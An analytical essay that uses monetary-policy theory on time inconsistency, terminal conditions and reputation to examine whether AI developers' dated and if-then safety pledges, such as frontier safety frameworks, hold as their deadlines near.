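# Do dated safety pledges bind as the deadline nears? Central bank commitments and AI developers' promises compared

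## Promises, deadlines and the temptation to break them

A dated safety pledge is an AI developer's public promise to put a safeguard in place by a stated date, or to refrain from doing something until then. Suppose a developer announces in January that it will secure its most capable model against a well-funded thief by the end of December. By late November, the work is behind schedule. Finishing on time would take engineers off the next product and delay its launch by a quarter, while a rival is about to release its own. The company can delay the product to meet the deadline, announce a later date for the safeguard, or miss the deadline without saying anything.

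Central banks, which set interest rates and control the money supply, have faced the temptation to break their promises for decades. They promise low inflation, or a fixed interest rate until a given year, and people rely on these promises when they sign wage contracts and buy bonds. Economists have modelled when such promises hold and can check their models against several episodes. The first comparable AI safety pledges date only from 2023. The comparison is limited because AI developers, unlike central banks, usually have competitors and no legal mandate.

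### Why a good plan stops being good

A plan is time inconsistent if it is best for its maker when announced but stops being best once others have acted on it. The economists Kydland and Prescott gave the problem its standard form in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), where one example is a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build houses there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams and levees. If people build anyway, the government's goals stay the same but its best policy changes, because there are now houses worth the expense of protecting. People can foresee this, so they build, and the army's engineers then put up the levees.

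Governments face the same temptation with patents. Promising inventors a temporary monopoly draws money into research, but once an invention exists, society does better if everyone may copy it.

Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, in every period, it is the best choice given what has already happened and given that later choices will follow the same principle. Take two periods. Write $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the government's policies, $x_1$ and $x_2$ for what people decide in each period, and $S$ for the goal that everyone agrees on. A government that chooses $p_2$ only when the second period arrives treats $x_1$ as settled and sets

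$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial p_2} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial p_2} = 0.$$

A government that could bind itself at the start would add one more term to the left-hand side:

$$\frac{\partial x_1}{\partial p_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial x_1}\right].$$

This term measures how foreseeing the later policy changes what people do in the first period. By the second period they have already acted, so the government no longer has any reason to count the effect. The two policies are the same only if the term is zero, which happens when people's early decisions do not depend on the later policy or do not affect the goal.

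A broken promise is not in itself evidence of short-sightedness. Kydland and Prescott state that their policymaker weighs the entire future, but no mechanism makes a later policymaker count the effect of its choices on earlier expectations. Time inconsistency also does not require bad news. If a safeguard turns out to cost three times the estimate, the developer would have reason to drop it even if nobody had heard of the pledge. In the flood plain example, by contrast, nothing unforeseen happens. Actual cases tend to combine time inconsistency with unforeseen changes, which makes them harder to interpret than the models.

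### The inflation example in numbers

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, expressed the monetary version of this temptation as a short formula for the policymaker's loss. Inflation does harm, and does increasingly more as it rises. But inflation above what people expected reduces the loss, because it can lift output and employment for a time and it shrinks the real value of the government's debts. On their figures, the United States had about $1 trillion of public debt in 1981, so one percentage point of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government.

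If the cost parameter is 1 and the benefit parameter is 4, the loss in one period is

$$\text{loss} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{inflation})^2 - 4\,(\text{inflation} - \text{expected inflation}).$$

Suppose the central bank promises zero inflation and people believe it. If the bank keeps the promise, both terms are zero and so is the loss. If it allows 1% inflation instead, the loss is 0.5 − 4, or −3.5, a gain of 3.5. The gain is 6 at 2% inflation, 7.5 at 3% and 8 at 4%. At 5% it falls back to 7.5, because the last percentage point of inflation adds more to the loss than the extra surprise takes away. The bank therefore gains most by choosing 4%, and Barro and Gordon call this gain of 8 the temptation.

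The public can do the same calculation. People who understand the bank's position expect 4% inflation from the outset and set wages and prices accordingly. The bank then delivers 4%, which surprises nobody, and its loss is 8.

| | People expect 0% | People expect 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Bank delivers 0% | loss of 0 | loss of 16 |
| Bank delivers 4% | gain of 8 | loss of 8 |

The bank does better by 8 if it delivers 4% inflation, whatever people expect, so announcing zero inflation changes nothing unless something holds the bank to it. The 16 in the top right corner is the bank's loss when it keeps its word but the public doesn't believe it. Wages have then risen by 4% while prices have not, and the economy suffers because inflation is lower than expected. Credibility is the degree to which others expect an announced commitment to be carried out, and it determines which column the bank is in.

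The temptation also grows faster than the stakes. It equals the square of the benefit parameter divided by twice the cost parameter, so if the value of surprise inflation doubles, as it might in a war or a recession, the temptation quadruples, from 8 to 32. A promise that looked safe when it was announced can become very hard to keep by the time it falls due.

The argument so far covers a single period. A central bank that expects to make promises again next year has a reputation to lose, which can keep inflation below 4%. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency*, a plain-language primer, emphasizes the policymaker's horizon, the span of time over which a commitment is expected to hold. A central banker with a short horizon has the most to gain from a temporary boom. The primer attributes the spread of independent central banks whose officers serve long terms to this problem.

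How much of this applies to an AI developer depends on who has acted on its pledge. Legislators may have held off from regulating, researchers may have taken jobs at the company, and rival developers may have made matching promises. If so, the developer has benefited from its promise before having to keep it, much as the central bank has once wages are settled. If nobody relied on the pledge, dropping it is a change of plan, and the theory adds little. The central bank also gains from breaking its promise only if people are surprised, whereas a developer that skips a safeguard saves money and time either way, so public distrust may not remove its incentive to break the promise.

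### Three kinds of promise

A hold-until promise is a promise to keep doing something until a stated date. The Reserve Bank of Australia made one when it promised to hold down a government bond yield until 2024, and an AI developer makes one when it suspends training of its next model until a given month. As the date nears, less of the promise remains to be kept, and people turn their attention to what happens afterwards, which the promise does not cover.

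In 2013 the Bank of Japan promised to reach 2% inflation in about two years. In 2024 sixteen AI companies announced that they intended to have safety frameworks ready by the following year's AI summit in France. Both were deliver-by promises, which are promises to produce or achieve something by a stated date. How near such a deadline is depends on how much work is left relative to the time remaining. Outsiders can follow inflation month by month, but they can rarely see how far a company has got with a safeguard. The company may know six months ahead that it will miss the deadline, and can reword the promise while the date still looks distant to them.

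The maker of an if-then promise undertakes to act when a stated condition is met, whenever that happens. The Bank of England set such a condition in 2013, when it said it would not consider raising its interest rate until unemployment had fallen to 7%. For AI, the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if they are not ready. Because these promises have no fixed date, "the deadline nears" means that the condition is closer to being met, as unemployment falls towards 7% or a model's test results rise towards a capability threshold, the level of ability that a developer has said will bring stronger safeguards or other action.

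The Bank of England's trigger was harder to tamper with than an AI developer's usually is. The Bank relied on official statistics compiled by another body, whereas a developer usually chooses the threshold, designs and runs the test, and decides how fast to train the models that will reach it. The test is also imprecise. The Carnegie Endowment primer points out that a model which seems to lack a capability may show it under different prompting or with better tools, and that a model which seems to have it may only have memorised similar problems. The primer recommends a buffer, so that safeguards fall due when the tests suggest that the capability is close, without waiting for proof that it has arrived. A buffer is prudent, but it leaves the developer to judge what counts as close when it has a strong incentive to decide that the capability is not close yet.

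### Where AI developers write their promises down

Most if-then promises about AI appear in frontier safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. The main risks are help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers that have published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and sixteen companies agreed to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) names Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek among the large developers that still have none. California now requires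 a framework from any company that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025).

The documents differ in how much they promise. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting a model's release in nine, and conditions for halting its development in eight. Meta's framework, for example, commits the company to stop development if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Google DeepMind's 2024 version was looser. If a model reached a threshold before the protections were ready, the company would either pause or put "additional protocols" in place, such as more precise early-warning tests, and a developer can satisfy wording like that without stopping anything.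 Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, add that there are few outside checks on compliance, because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and no standard external audit exists.

All twelve frameworks also allow for their own revision, so a developer can rewrite an if-then promise before the trigger arrives without breaking any rule. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive versions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The figure is approximate, since a language model did the first round of coding and no second person coded the texts independently. It also covers all changes, however far off the trigger was, so it doesn't show whether approaching deadlines lead developers to weaken their promises.

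### Three ways a promise can fail near its end

The maker of a promise may gain by breaking it. In the inflation example, the central bank can deliver zero inflation but prefers not to. A developer is in the same position if it has the staff and money to finish a safeguard on time but would rather spend them on a product. The distinguishing feature of this kind of failure is that a large enough penalty would have prevented it.

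A promise can also lose its effect because nobody knows what will follow it, even if it is kept to the last day. Suppose a central bank promises zero inflation until the end of December but makes no commitment for January onwards. A twelve-month wage contract signed at the start of December has one month inside the promise and eleven outside. If workers and employers expect 4% inflation from January, they will expect an average of about 3.7% over the contract, although the bank has broken nothing. The promise lacks a terminal condition, meaning whatever fixes the outcome at the end of the horizon. A pause in AI training with an end date but no stated terms for resuming has the same gap. Staff and rivals will prepare for the restart, so some of what the pause was meant to achieve will be lost before it ends. Announcing what comes next might help if people believed it, but a penalty for breaking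 the promise would not.

The maker of a promise may also be unable to keep it. A central bank sets its own interest rate but can only influence inflation, so a promise to reach an inflation target by a given date carries a risk that a promise about the interest rate does not. AI developers face a similar risk when they promise safeguards that nobody has yet invented. The Carnegie Endowment's 2024 primer described one of these, training a model to refuse dangerous requests reliably without refusing nearly everything, as an open problem that might not be solved within any particular period. No penalty for missing a deadline can guarantee that the research will succeed in time.

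Failing to keep a promise because the task was impossible and choosing not to keep it can look alike from the outside. In both cases the deadline passes without the safeguard, and a company that found the promise too burdensome has reason to claim that the task was impossible. Some evidence distinguishes the two: how much the company had spent on the task, how much it stood to save by stopping, whether it had said what would come afterwards, and whether others in its position completed the same task.

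If-then promises make it easier in one respect to tell whether a developer was unable to keep its word or chose not to, because a well-drafted one already provides for inability. Under the Carnegie Endowment's approach, a developer that cannot put the protections in place should not release the dangerous model, or even store it, until it can. A developer can hold a model back without inventing anything, though it loses revenue and perhaps its lead over competitors. So if it reaches its threshold without the promised safeguards and releases the model anyway, inability may explain why the safeguards are missing but not why it released the model.

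## An interest-rate anchor for prices with a known end date

Most central banks steer inflation by setting a short-term interest rate and letting the quantity of money adjust to what people want to hold at that rate. The interest rate serves as the nominal anchor, the policy or quantity that determines the price level and people's expectations of it. If people expect the bank to abandon this strategy at some future date, the anchor can weaken before then. *Inflation targeting strategy and its credibility* (Posada, 2023) considers the strategy first without an end date and then with one.

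### Prices when nobody expects an end

The Fisher equation, named after the economist Irving Fisher, links the interest rate on a loan to the inflation that people expect:

$$1 + R = (1 + r)(1 + \pi^e).$$

Here $R$ is the central bank's policy rate, $\pi^e$ is expected inflation, and $r$ is the real interest rate, which is what a lender earns after inflation. Posada treats $r$ as a constant outside the bank's control and puts it at 1.5% in a numerical example. If the bank sets $R$ at 4.55% and people fully believe in the strategy, expected inflation is 1.0455/1.015 − 1, or 3%.

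In Posada's long-run case, a permanently higher interest rate goes with higher inflation, because $r$ doesn't move. A bank that wanted 5% inflation would set a rate of about 6.6%. A temporary increase still lowers inflation, which is the effect news reports usually describe. Posada models this increase as a premium that the bank adds to its long-run rate after a shock and later removes.

In standard theory, the price level equals the money supply divided by the demand for real balances, which is the amount of purchasing power people want to hold as money. Once the interest rate has determined both the price level and the demand for real balances, the central bank supplies the one quantity of money consistent with them. If output is flat and prices rise by 3% a year, the money supply also grows by 3% a year. Someone who knows the policy rate and trusts the bank therefore learns nothing more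 about inflation from the money statistics.

Posada also simulates what a trusted bank has to do after an unforeseen shock lifts the price level by almost 10% in one period. In the first run, the bank leaves its rate at 4.55%, and prices gradually return to their old path. In the second, it raises the rate to 9% and then lowers it by half a point a period. Inflation drops almost to zero straight away but is later higher than in the first run for a while. Output hardly differs between the two runs. Posada concludes that strong reactions matter mainly for banks that lack credibility. That result depends a good deal on the assumption that people keep expecting 3% inflation whatever happens.

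### What sets the price level on the last day

Now suppose people expect the strategy to end at date $T$. Posada leaves the reason open. At $T$ there is no longer a policy rate from which to work out the following year's inflation, so the Fisher equation cannot supply the price level. People have to work it out from money instead:

$$\text{expected } P_T = \frac{\text{expected } M_T}{\text{expected } L_T},$$

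where $P_T$ is the price level at the end, $M_T$ the money supply and $L_T$ the demand for real balances. Until then the money supply has passively followed prices. At $T$ it has to be set independently, and it determines prices. It is the terminal condition of the model.

Both parts of the fraction are hard to forecast. Posada points out that money demand in the final year depends on the interest rate over the following year, which the market will set because the bank no longer does. If people expect 10% more money at $T$ than the 3% inflation path requires, they will expect a price level 10% above that path. If they also expect money to keep growing fast afterwards, they will foresee high interest rates and want to hold less of their wealth as money. A 3% fall in the demand for real balances would raise the expected overshoot to about 13%.

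The bank still sets the interest rate at 4.55%, and money still follows prices. But people now have a reason to study the money statistics, because they need to forecast money at $T$ to forecast inflation in the years before it. Posada says future inflation rates are likely to matter for the current one, but doesn't calculate by how much.

### How doubts about the end move prices today

Eagle (2004), in *Price Indeterminacy Reinvented*, supplies the missing calculation for the simplest case, a bare peg, in which the bank fixes its interest rate until $T$ and reacts to nothing in the meantime. Write $p$ for the logarithm of the price level and $i$ for the policy rate. The Fisher equation, applied to one period after another, gives

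$$E[p_t] = E[p_T] - \sum_{s=t}^{T-1} E[i_s - r_s],$$

where $E$ stands for what people expect. The sum is the inflation that the interest rates imply between now and the end. The peg fixes all of it, so any change in the price level that people expect at $T$ changes today's price level in the same proportion, however distant $T$ is.

Posada's numbers illustrate this. Let the price level be 100 today and the peg last ten years. At 3% inflation a year, people expect a price level of 134.4 at the end. Suppose they come to doubt what the bank will do then and expect 147.8 instead, 10% more. If today's prices stayed at 100, expected inflation over the decade would average 4%, and a loan at 4.55% would cost borrowers only about 0.5% a year in real terms. People would rather buy goods now than lend on those terms, so their spending pushes today's price level up to 110, where expected inflation is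 back at 3%. Prices adjust at once in Eagle's model, but the adjustment would take longer in a real economy, where firms change prices only now and then.

The effect is just as strong when $T$ is distant, and Eagle sees this as a further problem. People are usually less sure what the price level will be in thirty years than in three. Under a bare peg, all of that uncertainty carries over into their expectations of today's prices, and their confidence in those expectations could fall towards zero as $T$ moves further into the future.

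A bank can protect today's prices by responding to expected deviations along the way. Eagle (2007), in *The Eventual Failure and Price Indeterminacy of Inflation Targeting*, considers a bank with a published target for the price level in every period, $P^*_t$. With constant output, its rule for the interest rate is

$$R_t = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\frac{P^*_{t+1}}{P^*_t}\left(E_t\!\left[\frac{P^*_{t+1}}{P_{t+1}}\right]\right)^{-\tau}.$$

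In this formula, $R_t$ is one plus the interest rate, $\beta$ measures how much people value next period's consumption relative to this period's, and $\tau$ measures how strongly the bank responds. When people expect next period's prices to be above target, the fraction inside the brackets is less than 1. Raising it to a negative power gives a number above 1, so the bank sets a higher rate.

Eagle combines the rule with a version of the Fisher equation, $1/P_t = \beta R_t E_t[1/P_{t+1}]$. The $\beta$ cancels, and what remains is

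$$\frac{P^*_t}{P_t} = \left(E_t\!\left[\frac{P^*_{t+1}}{P_{t+1}}\right]\right)^{1-\tau}.$$

Economists solve such an equation by backward induction, which means working out behaviour in the last period first, then in the one before it, and so on to the present. Each step back multiplies the exponent by another $1-\tau$, so that

$$\frac{P^*_t}{P_t} = \left(E_t\!\left[\frac{P^*_T}{P_T}\right]\right)^{(1-\tau)^{T-t}}.$$

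With $\tau$ at 0.2, a final price level expected to be 10% above target has the following effect:

| Periods until the end | Today's price under a bare peg | Today's price under Eagle's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% above path | 0.1% above path |
| 10 | 10% above path | 1.0% above path |
| 5 | 10% above path | 3.2% above path |
| 3 | 10% above path | 5.0% above path |
| 1 | 10% above path | 7.9% above path |

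The algebra holds, with two qualifications. The last formula is exact only if people learn nothing new about the final price level before it arrives, because the average of a power generally differs from the power of an average. Also, the link to a distant end weakens only if $\tau$ is between 0 and 2, whereas Eagle writes that any positive $\tau$ is enough. The link disappears when $\tau$ is exactly 1. When $\tau$ is above 1, an expected overshoot at the end alternately lowers and raises prices from one period to the next, and if $\tau$ is above 2 these swings grow with distance from the end.

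The rule works because it lets some of the expected rise in prices happen later. One period before the end, the bank's rate is about two percentage points higher than it would otherwise be, and expected inflation is higher by about the same amount. Prices can therefore be 7.9% above path today and 10% above path next period. Under the bare peg, no extra inflation can occur before the end, so prices have to rise the full 10% above path immediately.

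But the rule does not determine what happens at the end. If people's doubts stay the same throughout, their effect on current prices grows from 1% to almost 8% over the last ten periods, even though the bank keeps following its rule. Ten periods before the end, prices would look almost perfectly anchored, but that would not show that people trusted the arrangements for the end.

Eagle had found the same pattern in 2004 with a rule that responds to the price level expected in the current period. Under that rule, the effect of the end is multiplied by $1/(1+\varphi)$ for each period that remains before it, where $\varphi$ is the strength of the response, so a $\varphi$ of 0.25 gives the same figures as a $\tau$ of 0.2. If the effect shrinks faster than people's uncertainty about distant prices grows, a remote end does little harm. Eagle adds that people may trust the bank more when they see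 it act in every period than when it waits until $T$ to act.

### Eagle's stronger claim about inflation targets

Most central banks target inflation and few target the price level, a difference that matters when inflation misses the target. Suppose both kinds of bank aim for 2% a year from a price level of 1.00, and inflation is 3% in the first year. A bank with a price-level target still aims for 1.0404 at the end of the second year, so it needs inflation of about 1%. A bank with an inflation target accepts the higher price level and aims for 2% again, which would bring prices to 1.0506.

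Eagle argues that an inflation target leaves today's price level undetermined whenever the horizon is finite, because it never commits the bank to a particular price level. The shortest case has two periods, 0 and 1, so $T = 1$. Last period's price level was 1.00, and the target is 2% in both periods. The unknowns are inflation in period 0 and in period 1.

In period 1 nobody will lend, because there is no later period in which to repay, so the bank uses the money supply to produce 2% inflation. In period 0 it sets the interest rate consistent with 2% inflation in the following period, and the Fisher equation gives 2% for period 1 again. Both equations determine inflation in period 1, and neither determines the price level in period 0. Prices of 1.00 and then 1.02 satisfy them, and so do 1.02 and 1.0404, or 1.05 and 1.071. With a longer horizon there are $T + 1$ unknown inflation rates and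 $T + 1$ equations, but two of the equations concern only the final period, which leaves $T - 1$ equations for the other $T$ unknowns.

This departs sharply from the standard view, and the count depends on how the bank behaves just before the end. In the two-period case, Eagle's bank does not respond in period 0 to inflation in period 0. If it instead set a higher rate whenever current inflation exceeded 2%, the Fisher equation would then imply inflation above 2% in period 1, but the money supply in period 1 would still produce exactly 2%. The two are consistent only if inflation in period 0 is also 2%, which determines the price level. Eagle rejects this version because the current price level depends on the interest rate, so the bank cannot observe the price level before setting the rate. This objection is reasonable in a model where prices adjust instantly, but weaker in an actual economy,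 where firms have already set many of their prices when the bank meets.

Eagle predicted that once the public understood inflation targeting, it would fail much as Keynesian policies had in the 1970s. Almost twenty years later, central banks still use inflation targets, and the predicted failure has not happened. A modified example from the same paper has held up better. In it, the bank targets 2% inflation for three periods but announces at the start that the price level in period 3 will be 1.02 cubed. Backward induction from that figure determines all the earlier price levels: 1.02 squared in period 2, 1.02 in period 1 and 1.00 today. Eagle stresses that people must know the figure beforehand, and that a bank that chose a price-level target only after abandoning its inflation target would not get this benefit.

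### The standard view and its critics

The usual defence of inflation targeting assumes that there is no last period. Its best-known version is Michael Woodford's, from 2003, and it relies on the Taylor principle, by which the central bank raises its interest rate by more than one percentage point for each additional point of inflation. Cochrane (2011), in *Determinacy and Identification with Taylor Rules*, reduces the argument to a line of algebra before attacking it. Leave out random shocks and measure inflation, $\pi$, as a deviation from target. The Fisher equation and the bank's rule together imply

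$$E_t[\pi_{t+1}] = \phi\,\pi_t,$$

where $\phi$ is the bank's response to inflation. If $\phi$ is 1.5 and inflation is one point above target today, people must expect it to be 1.5 points above next period, 2.25 the period after, and about 58 points above after ten periods. Only a deviation of exactly zero avoids an explosion. Woodford and others select that path and discard the rest, and so inflation is determinate.

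Cochrane objects that economics gives no reason to discard the other paths. Theory can rule out paths on which real wealth grows without limit, but it does not rule out runaway prices, and hyperinflations have happened. Magill and Quinzii (2014), in *Term structure and forward guidance as instruments of monetary policy*, agree that an analysis confined to paths near the target selects one outcome without eliminating the others. Eagle compares the standard argument to a car whose cruise control speeds up when the car is going too fast. By the same reasoning, the driver could conclude that the car must already be at exactly the right speed, since any other speed would end in disaster.

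One alternative anchor for prices is the government's budget. Magill and Quinzii show that if the government sets future taxes in real terms and does not adjust them to its debts, only one price level today makes the real value of its debts match the resources it will have to pay them. If it always adjusts taxes to keep its debt under control, that restriction disappears and today's price level is indeterminate again. Cochrane favours the budget explanation because he finds it more coherent. It also depends on beliefs about the distant future, in this case about taxes.

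In *Determinacy in New Keynesian Models*, Minford and Srinivasan (2010) keep the ordinary interest-rate rule but add a commitment by the central bank to switch to controlling the money supply if inflation ever runs away. Suppose people expect the switch $N$ periods from now. Because they expect inflation to stop then, they will want to hold more money at that date, which lowers inflation. Knowing this, they delay purchases in the period before, and inflation falls in that period too. By backward induction, the runaway path never starts, and the bank never has to carry out its threat, which Minford and Srinivasan call the "Big Stick" in the closet. They consider the threat believable because the bank would want to stop a runaway inflation anyway.

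Cochrane's distinction between stopping an inflation and making it impossible counts against part of this argument. People can consistently expect prices to accelerate for several years until the bank steps in and stabilises them, so the prospect of intervention does not rule out that path. Minford and Srinivasan's switch avoids the problem if the bank has announced in advance the price level, or the quantity of money, that it will enforce at the date of the switch. A promise only to restore steady inflation is too weak, because steady inflation can begin from any price level. Eagle's modified example leads to the same requirement.

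A more recent reply, Angeletos and Lian's *Determinacy without the Taylor Principle* (2022), needs no such threat. They point out that self-fulfilling inflation requires an endless chain of people. Consumers respond to an irrelevant event today only because they expect tomorrow's consumers to respond to it, and tomorrow's consumers expect the same of those after them. Angeletos and Lian then assume that memory of past events fades slightly. If 1% of people lose track of an event in each period, 37% still remember it after 100 periods and fewer than 1% after 500. For the chain to continue, the shrinking group who remember would have to respond more and more strongly, without limit. People expect that to fail at some point, so nobody responds in the first place. Only the conventional outcome remains, even if the bank holds its interest rate fixed.

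Angeletos and Lian's result requires prices to be at least somewhat sticky. Prices in Eagle's model adjust instantly, so the result does not refute his equation count. It also covers only paths on which inflation stays within bounds, and Angeletos and Lian note that the central bank must still commit to keeping it there. In *Determinacy without the Taylor Principle*, a set of lecture slides on their paper, Bassetto (2024) observes that the Taylor principle and the budget explanation both rest on expectations of events far in the future, and asks which strategies can be credible so far ahead.

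Posada thinks the horizon hardly matters in a small open economy, because foreign prices and the exchange rate feed into domestic prices almost immediately. People can therefore look abroad for an anchor instead of working back from a final money supply. This argument is most convincing for a country that fixes its exchange rate. But Posada's own equation for a floating currency includes expected depreciation, which depends partly on what people think the central bank will do later, so doubts about the end could affect today's prices through the exchange rate.

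### When the successor policy is known

Central bank economists usually model a temporary interest-rate promise as a fixed rate for a limited time, followed by the bank's normal rule. Australia's promise to hold a bond yield until 2024 can naturally be thought of this way. Even with a normal rule to follow, more than one outcome may be possible. *Fixed interest rates over finite horizons* (Blake, 2012) obtains a single solution when unexpected changes in policy hold the rate at its fixed level, but infinitely many after a modification that makes the model better behaved.

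People must also believe that the promise will last until its date. Haberis, Harrison and Waldron (2014), in *Transitory interest-rate pegs under imperfect credibility*, used a Bank of England model to simulate a promise to keep interest rates at their floor for three quarters longer than people had expected. The promise had roughly half the effect on the economy if people saw a 5% chance in each period of an early return to the normal rule, even though they still thought the bank was more likely than not to keep its word.

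Haberis and his colleagues trace such doubts to the bank's incentive to break its promise. But the central bankers in Posada's and Eagle's models are not tempted to inflate, because Posada's aims only to hit the inflation target and Eagle's sets exactly the interest rate that the rule prescribes. In both models, the whole difficulty is what replaces the commitment when it ends.

The corresponding question for a safety pledge is what will govern the developer's conduct after the pledge ends, and whether the people relying on it can know that now. The pledge might be followed by another pledge, by a law, or by nothing beyond competition with other developers. Eagle's percentages do not carry over, because no equivalent of the Fisher equation ties a developer's conduct in one month to its conduct in the next. What follows the pledge matters most to people whose decisions run past the end date,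 as with a wage contract that outlasts an inflation promise. A legislator who shelves a bill for two years because of a one-year pledge has to guess what the developer will do in the second year.

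## Reputation when the last period is known

The bank in the inflation example gains 8 by breaking its promise, and in a single period nothing stops it. If it faces the same choice every year, people can punish a broken promise by refusing to believe the next one. The strength of that threat depends on how many years remain.

### Lost trust as a penalty

Suppose first that the game has no end and that one breach costs the bank its credibility for good. If it keeps its word, its loss is zero every year. If it breaks its word, it gains 8 this year and loses 8 in every later year, because people then expect 4% inflation and get it. Let $\delta$ be the discount factor, the weight the bank gives to next year's loss relative to this year's. The bank keeps its promise if

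$$8 \le 8\,(\delta + \delta^2 + \delta^3 + \dots) = \frac{8\,\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which holds whenever $\delta$ is at least one half. Put another way, the later years must add up, after discounting, to at least one full year. Barro (1986), in *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information*, states the same condition as a discount rate below 100% per period. With periods of a year, almost any government would meet it.

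The result depends heavily on how long people stay distrustful. In Barro and Gordon's 1983 model, people withhold trust for only one period. A bank that breaks a promise of zero inflation then loses at most $8\delta$, which is less than the 8 it gains, so nobody should believe the promise. With a discount factor $\delta$ of 0.9, the bank can still credibly promise inflation as low as about 0.2%.

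The theory does not determine how long the distrust lasts. Rogoff (1986), in *Reputational Constraints on Monetary Policy*, adds that even with no last period, people may expect 4% inflation every year, and the bank will then produce it. Repetition therefore makes it possible for a promise to hold, but only if people settle on believing it, and Rogoff finds no convincing account of how millions of separate wage-setters and lenders would do so.

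### How a promise unravels from the end

If the bank has a ten-year term and everyone knows it, the promise fails from year one. In year ten the bank has no future trust to protect, so it delivers 4%, and people expect 4%. In year nine the bank knows that people will expect 4% the following year whatever it does, so it gains nothing by keeping its word and delivers 4% again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, and it would also apply to a hundred-year term. Over the ten years the bank loses 8 a year, or 80 in total, when it would have lost nothing with a binding commitment.

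The game theorist Reinhard Selten found this pattern in a story about a chain store, and *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) starts from that story. A monopolist faces possible competitors one after another. A competitor that stays out earns 0. If it enters, it earns $b$, which is between 0 and 1, if the monopolist gives way, and $b - 1$ if the monopolist starts a price war. The monopolist earns more than 1 if the competitor stays out, 0 if it gives way and −1 if it fights.

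The monopolist has nobody left to frighten off after the last competitor, so it lets that competitor enter without a fight. The next-to-last competitor can work this out and enters too, and so on back to the first, so every competitor enters and the monopolist never fights. Common sense suggests that the monopolist should fight the first few competitors to frighten off the rest, and Kreps and Wilson took the implausible result as a sign that the model left out something important.

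### A small chance of a promiser who always keeps its word

Selten's argument requires the competitors to be certain that fighting hurts the monopolist. Kreps and Wilson replaced that certainty with a small doubt. With probability $p$, the monopolist is "strong", meaning it likes to fight and always does. Otherwise it is "weak" and has the payoffs described above. The competitors can judge which type they face only by watching what it does.

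In the last round, a weak monopolist gives way, so the chance of a fight is $p$. A competitor expects to earn $b - p$ by entering, so it stays out if $p$ is greater than $b$.

With two rounds left and $p$ below $b$, the only consistent outcome is that a weak monopolist fights some of the time. If it always fought, the last competitor would learn nothing from a fight and would enter anyway. If it never fought, a single fight would convince the last competitor that it was strong and keep that competitor out, so fighting would be profitable. It therefore fights just often enough that a fight raises the last competitor's belief that it is strong to exactly $b$. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence, that belief is $p$ divided by the overall chance of a fight, so the chance of a fight must be $p/b$. The current competitor stays out if this chance exceeds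 $b$, which means that $p$ exceeds $b^2$.

Each further round adds another factor of $b$. With $n$ rounds left, counting the current one, competitors stay out if

$$p > b^n.$$

The doubt needed to deter entry shrinks very fast as the number of remaining rounds grows. If $b$ is one half, a one-in-a-thousand suspicion that the monopolist is strong keeps competitors out whenever ten or more rounds remain. In a game of a hundred rounds, no competitor would enter in the first ninety. The number of rounds at the end in which competitors might enter depends on $p$ and $b$, so making the game longer only adds rounds without entry at the beginning.

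The economist Paul Milgrom pointed out to Kreps and Wilson that a reputation can work even when every competitor knows that the monopolist is weak, as long as each is unsure whether the others know it too.

### The same repair for an inflation promise

Backus and Driffill (1985) applied this reasoning to monetary policy in *Inflation and Reputation*. According to Driffill's summary in *Macroeconomic Policy Games with Incomplete Information*, doubt about the government's type can lead it to hold inflation at zero for most of the game without any formal commitment. Barro's version uses the loss formula from the inflation example, so its numbers can be calculated directly. A committed bank always delivers zero inflation. An uncommitted bank minimises its losses and may imitate the committed one for a while. Once it inflates, people recognise that it is uncommitted and expect 4% inflation from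 then on.

Without discounting, suppose an uncommitted bank can either inflate this year or wait and inflate next year. Inflating now gains it 8 this year, whatever people expect, but it then loses 8 next year because people no longer believe its promise. If it waits, it can surprise people who still partly believe it. If they expect inflation of $\pi^e$ next year, waiting improves that year's result by $16 - 4\pi^e$. The two plans are therefore equally good when people expect 2%. Since inflation can only be 0% or 4%, an expectation of 2% means that people see an even chance of a breach. Each year of zero inflation then doubles their belief that the bank is committed. That belief has to be one half in the last year, one quarter in the year before, one eighth before that, and so on, which is the Kreps and Wilson threshold with $b$ equal to one half.

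Suppose people start out thinking that there is a 5% chance the bank is committed.

| Years left, counting the current one | Belief that the bank is committed, if it has kept its word so far | Chance that an uncommitted bank keeps its word this year | Inflation people expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 5% | 79% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 47% | 2% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 43% | 2% |
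| 2 | 25% | 33% | 2% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 2% |

The promise holds fully as long as five or more years remain after the current one. During that time, even an uncommitted bank, which intends to cheat eventually, delivers zero inflation, and people rightly expect it to. After that the promise erodes, and an uncommitted bank has only about a 5% chance of reaching its last year without having inflated. The promise erodes sooner if the bank is less patient. At a discount factor of two thirds, the erosion starts when eleven years are left, and at one half or below, an uncommitted bank inflates in the first year.

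With five rounds left, a weak monopolist would also waver if challenged, but competitors still stay out, so its resolve isn't tested. A central bank's resolve is tested even without a challenger, because the bank is tempted to inflate every year. The same is true of an AI developer, which can save money by skipping a safeguard at any time.
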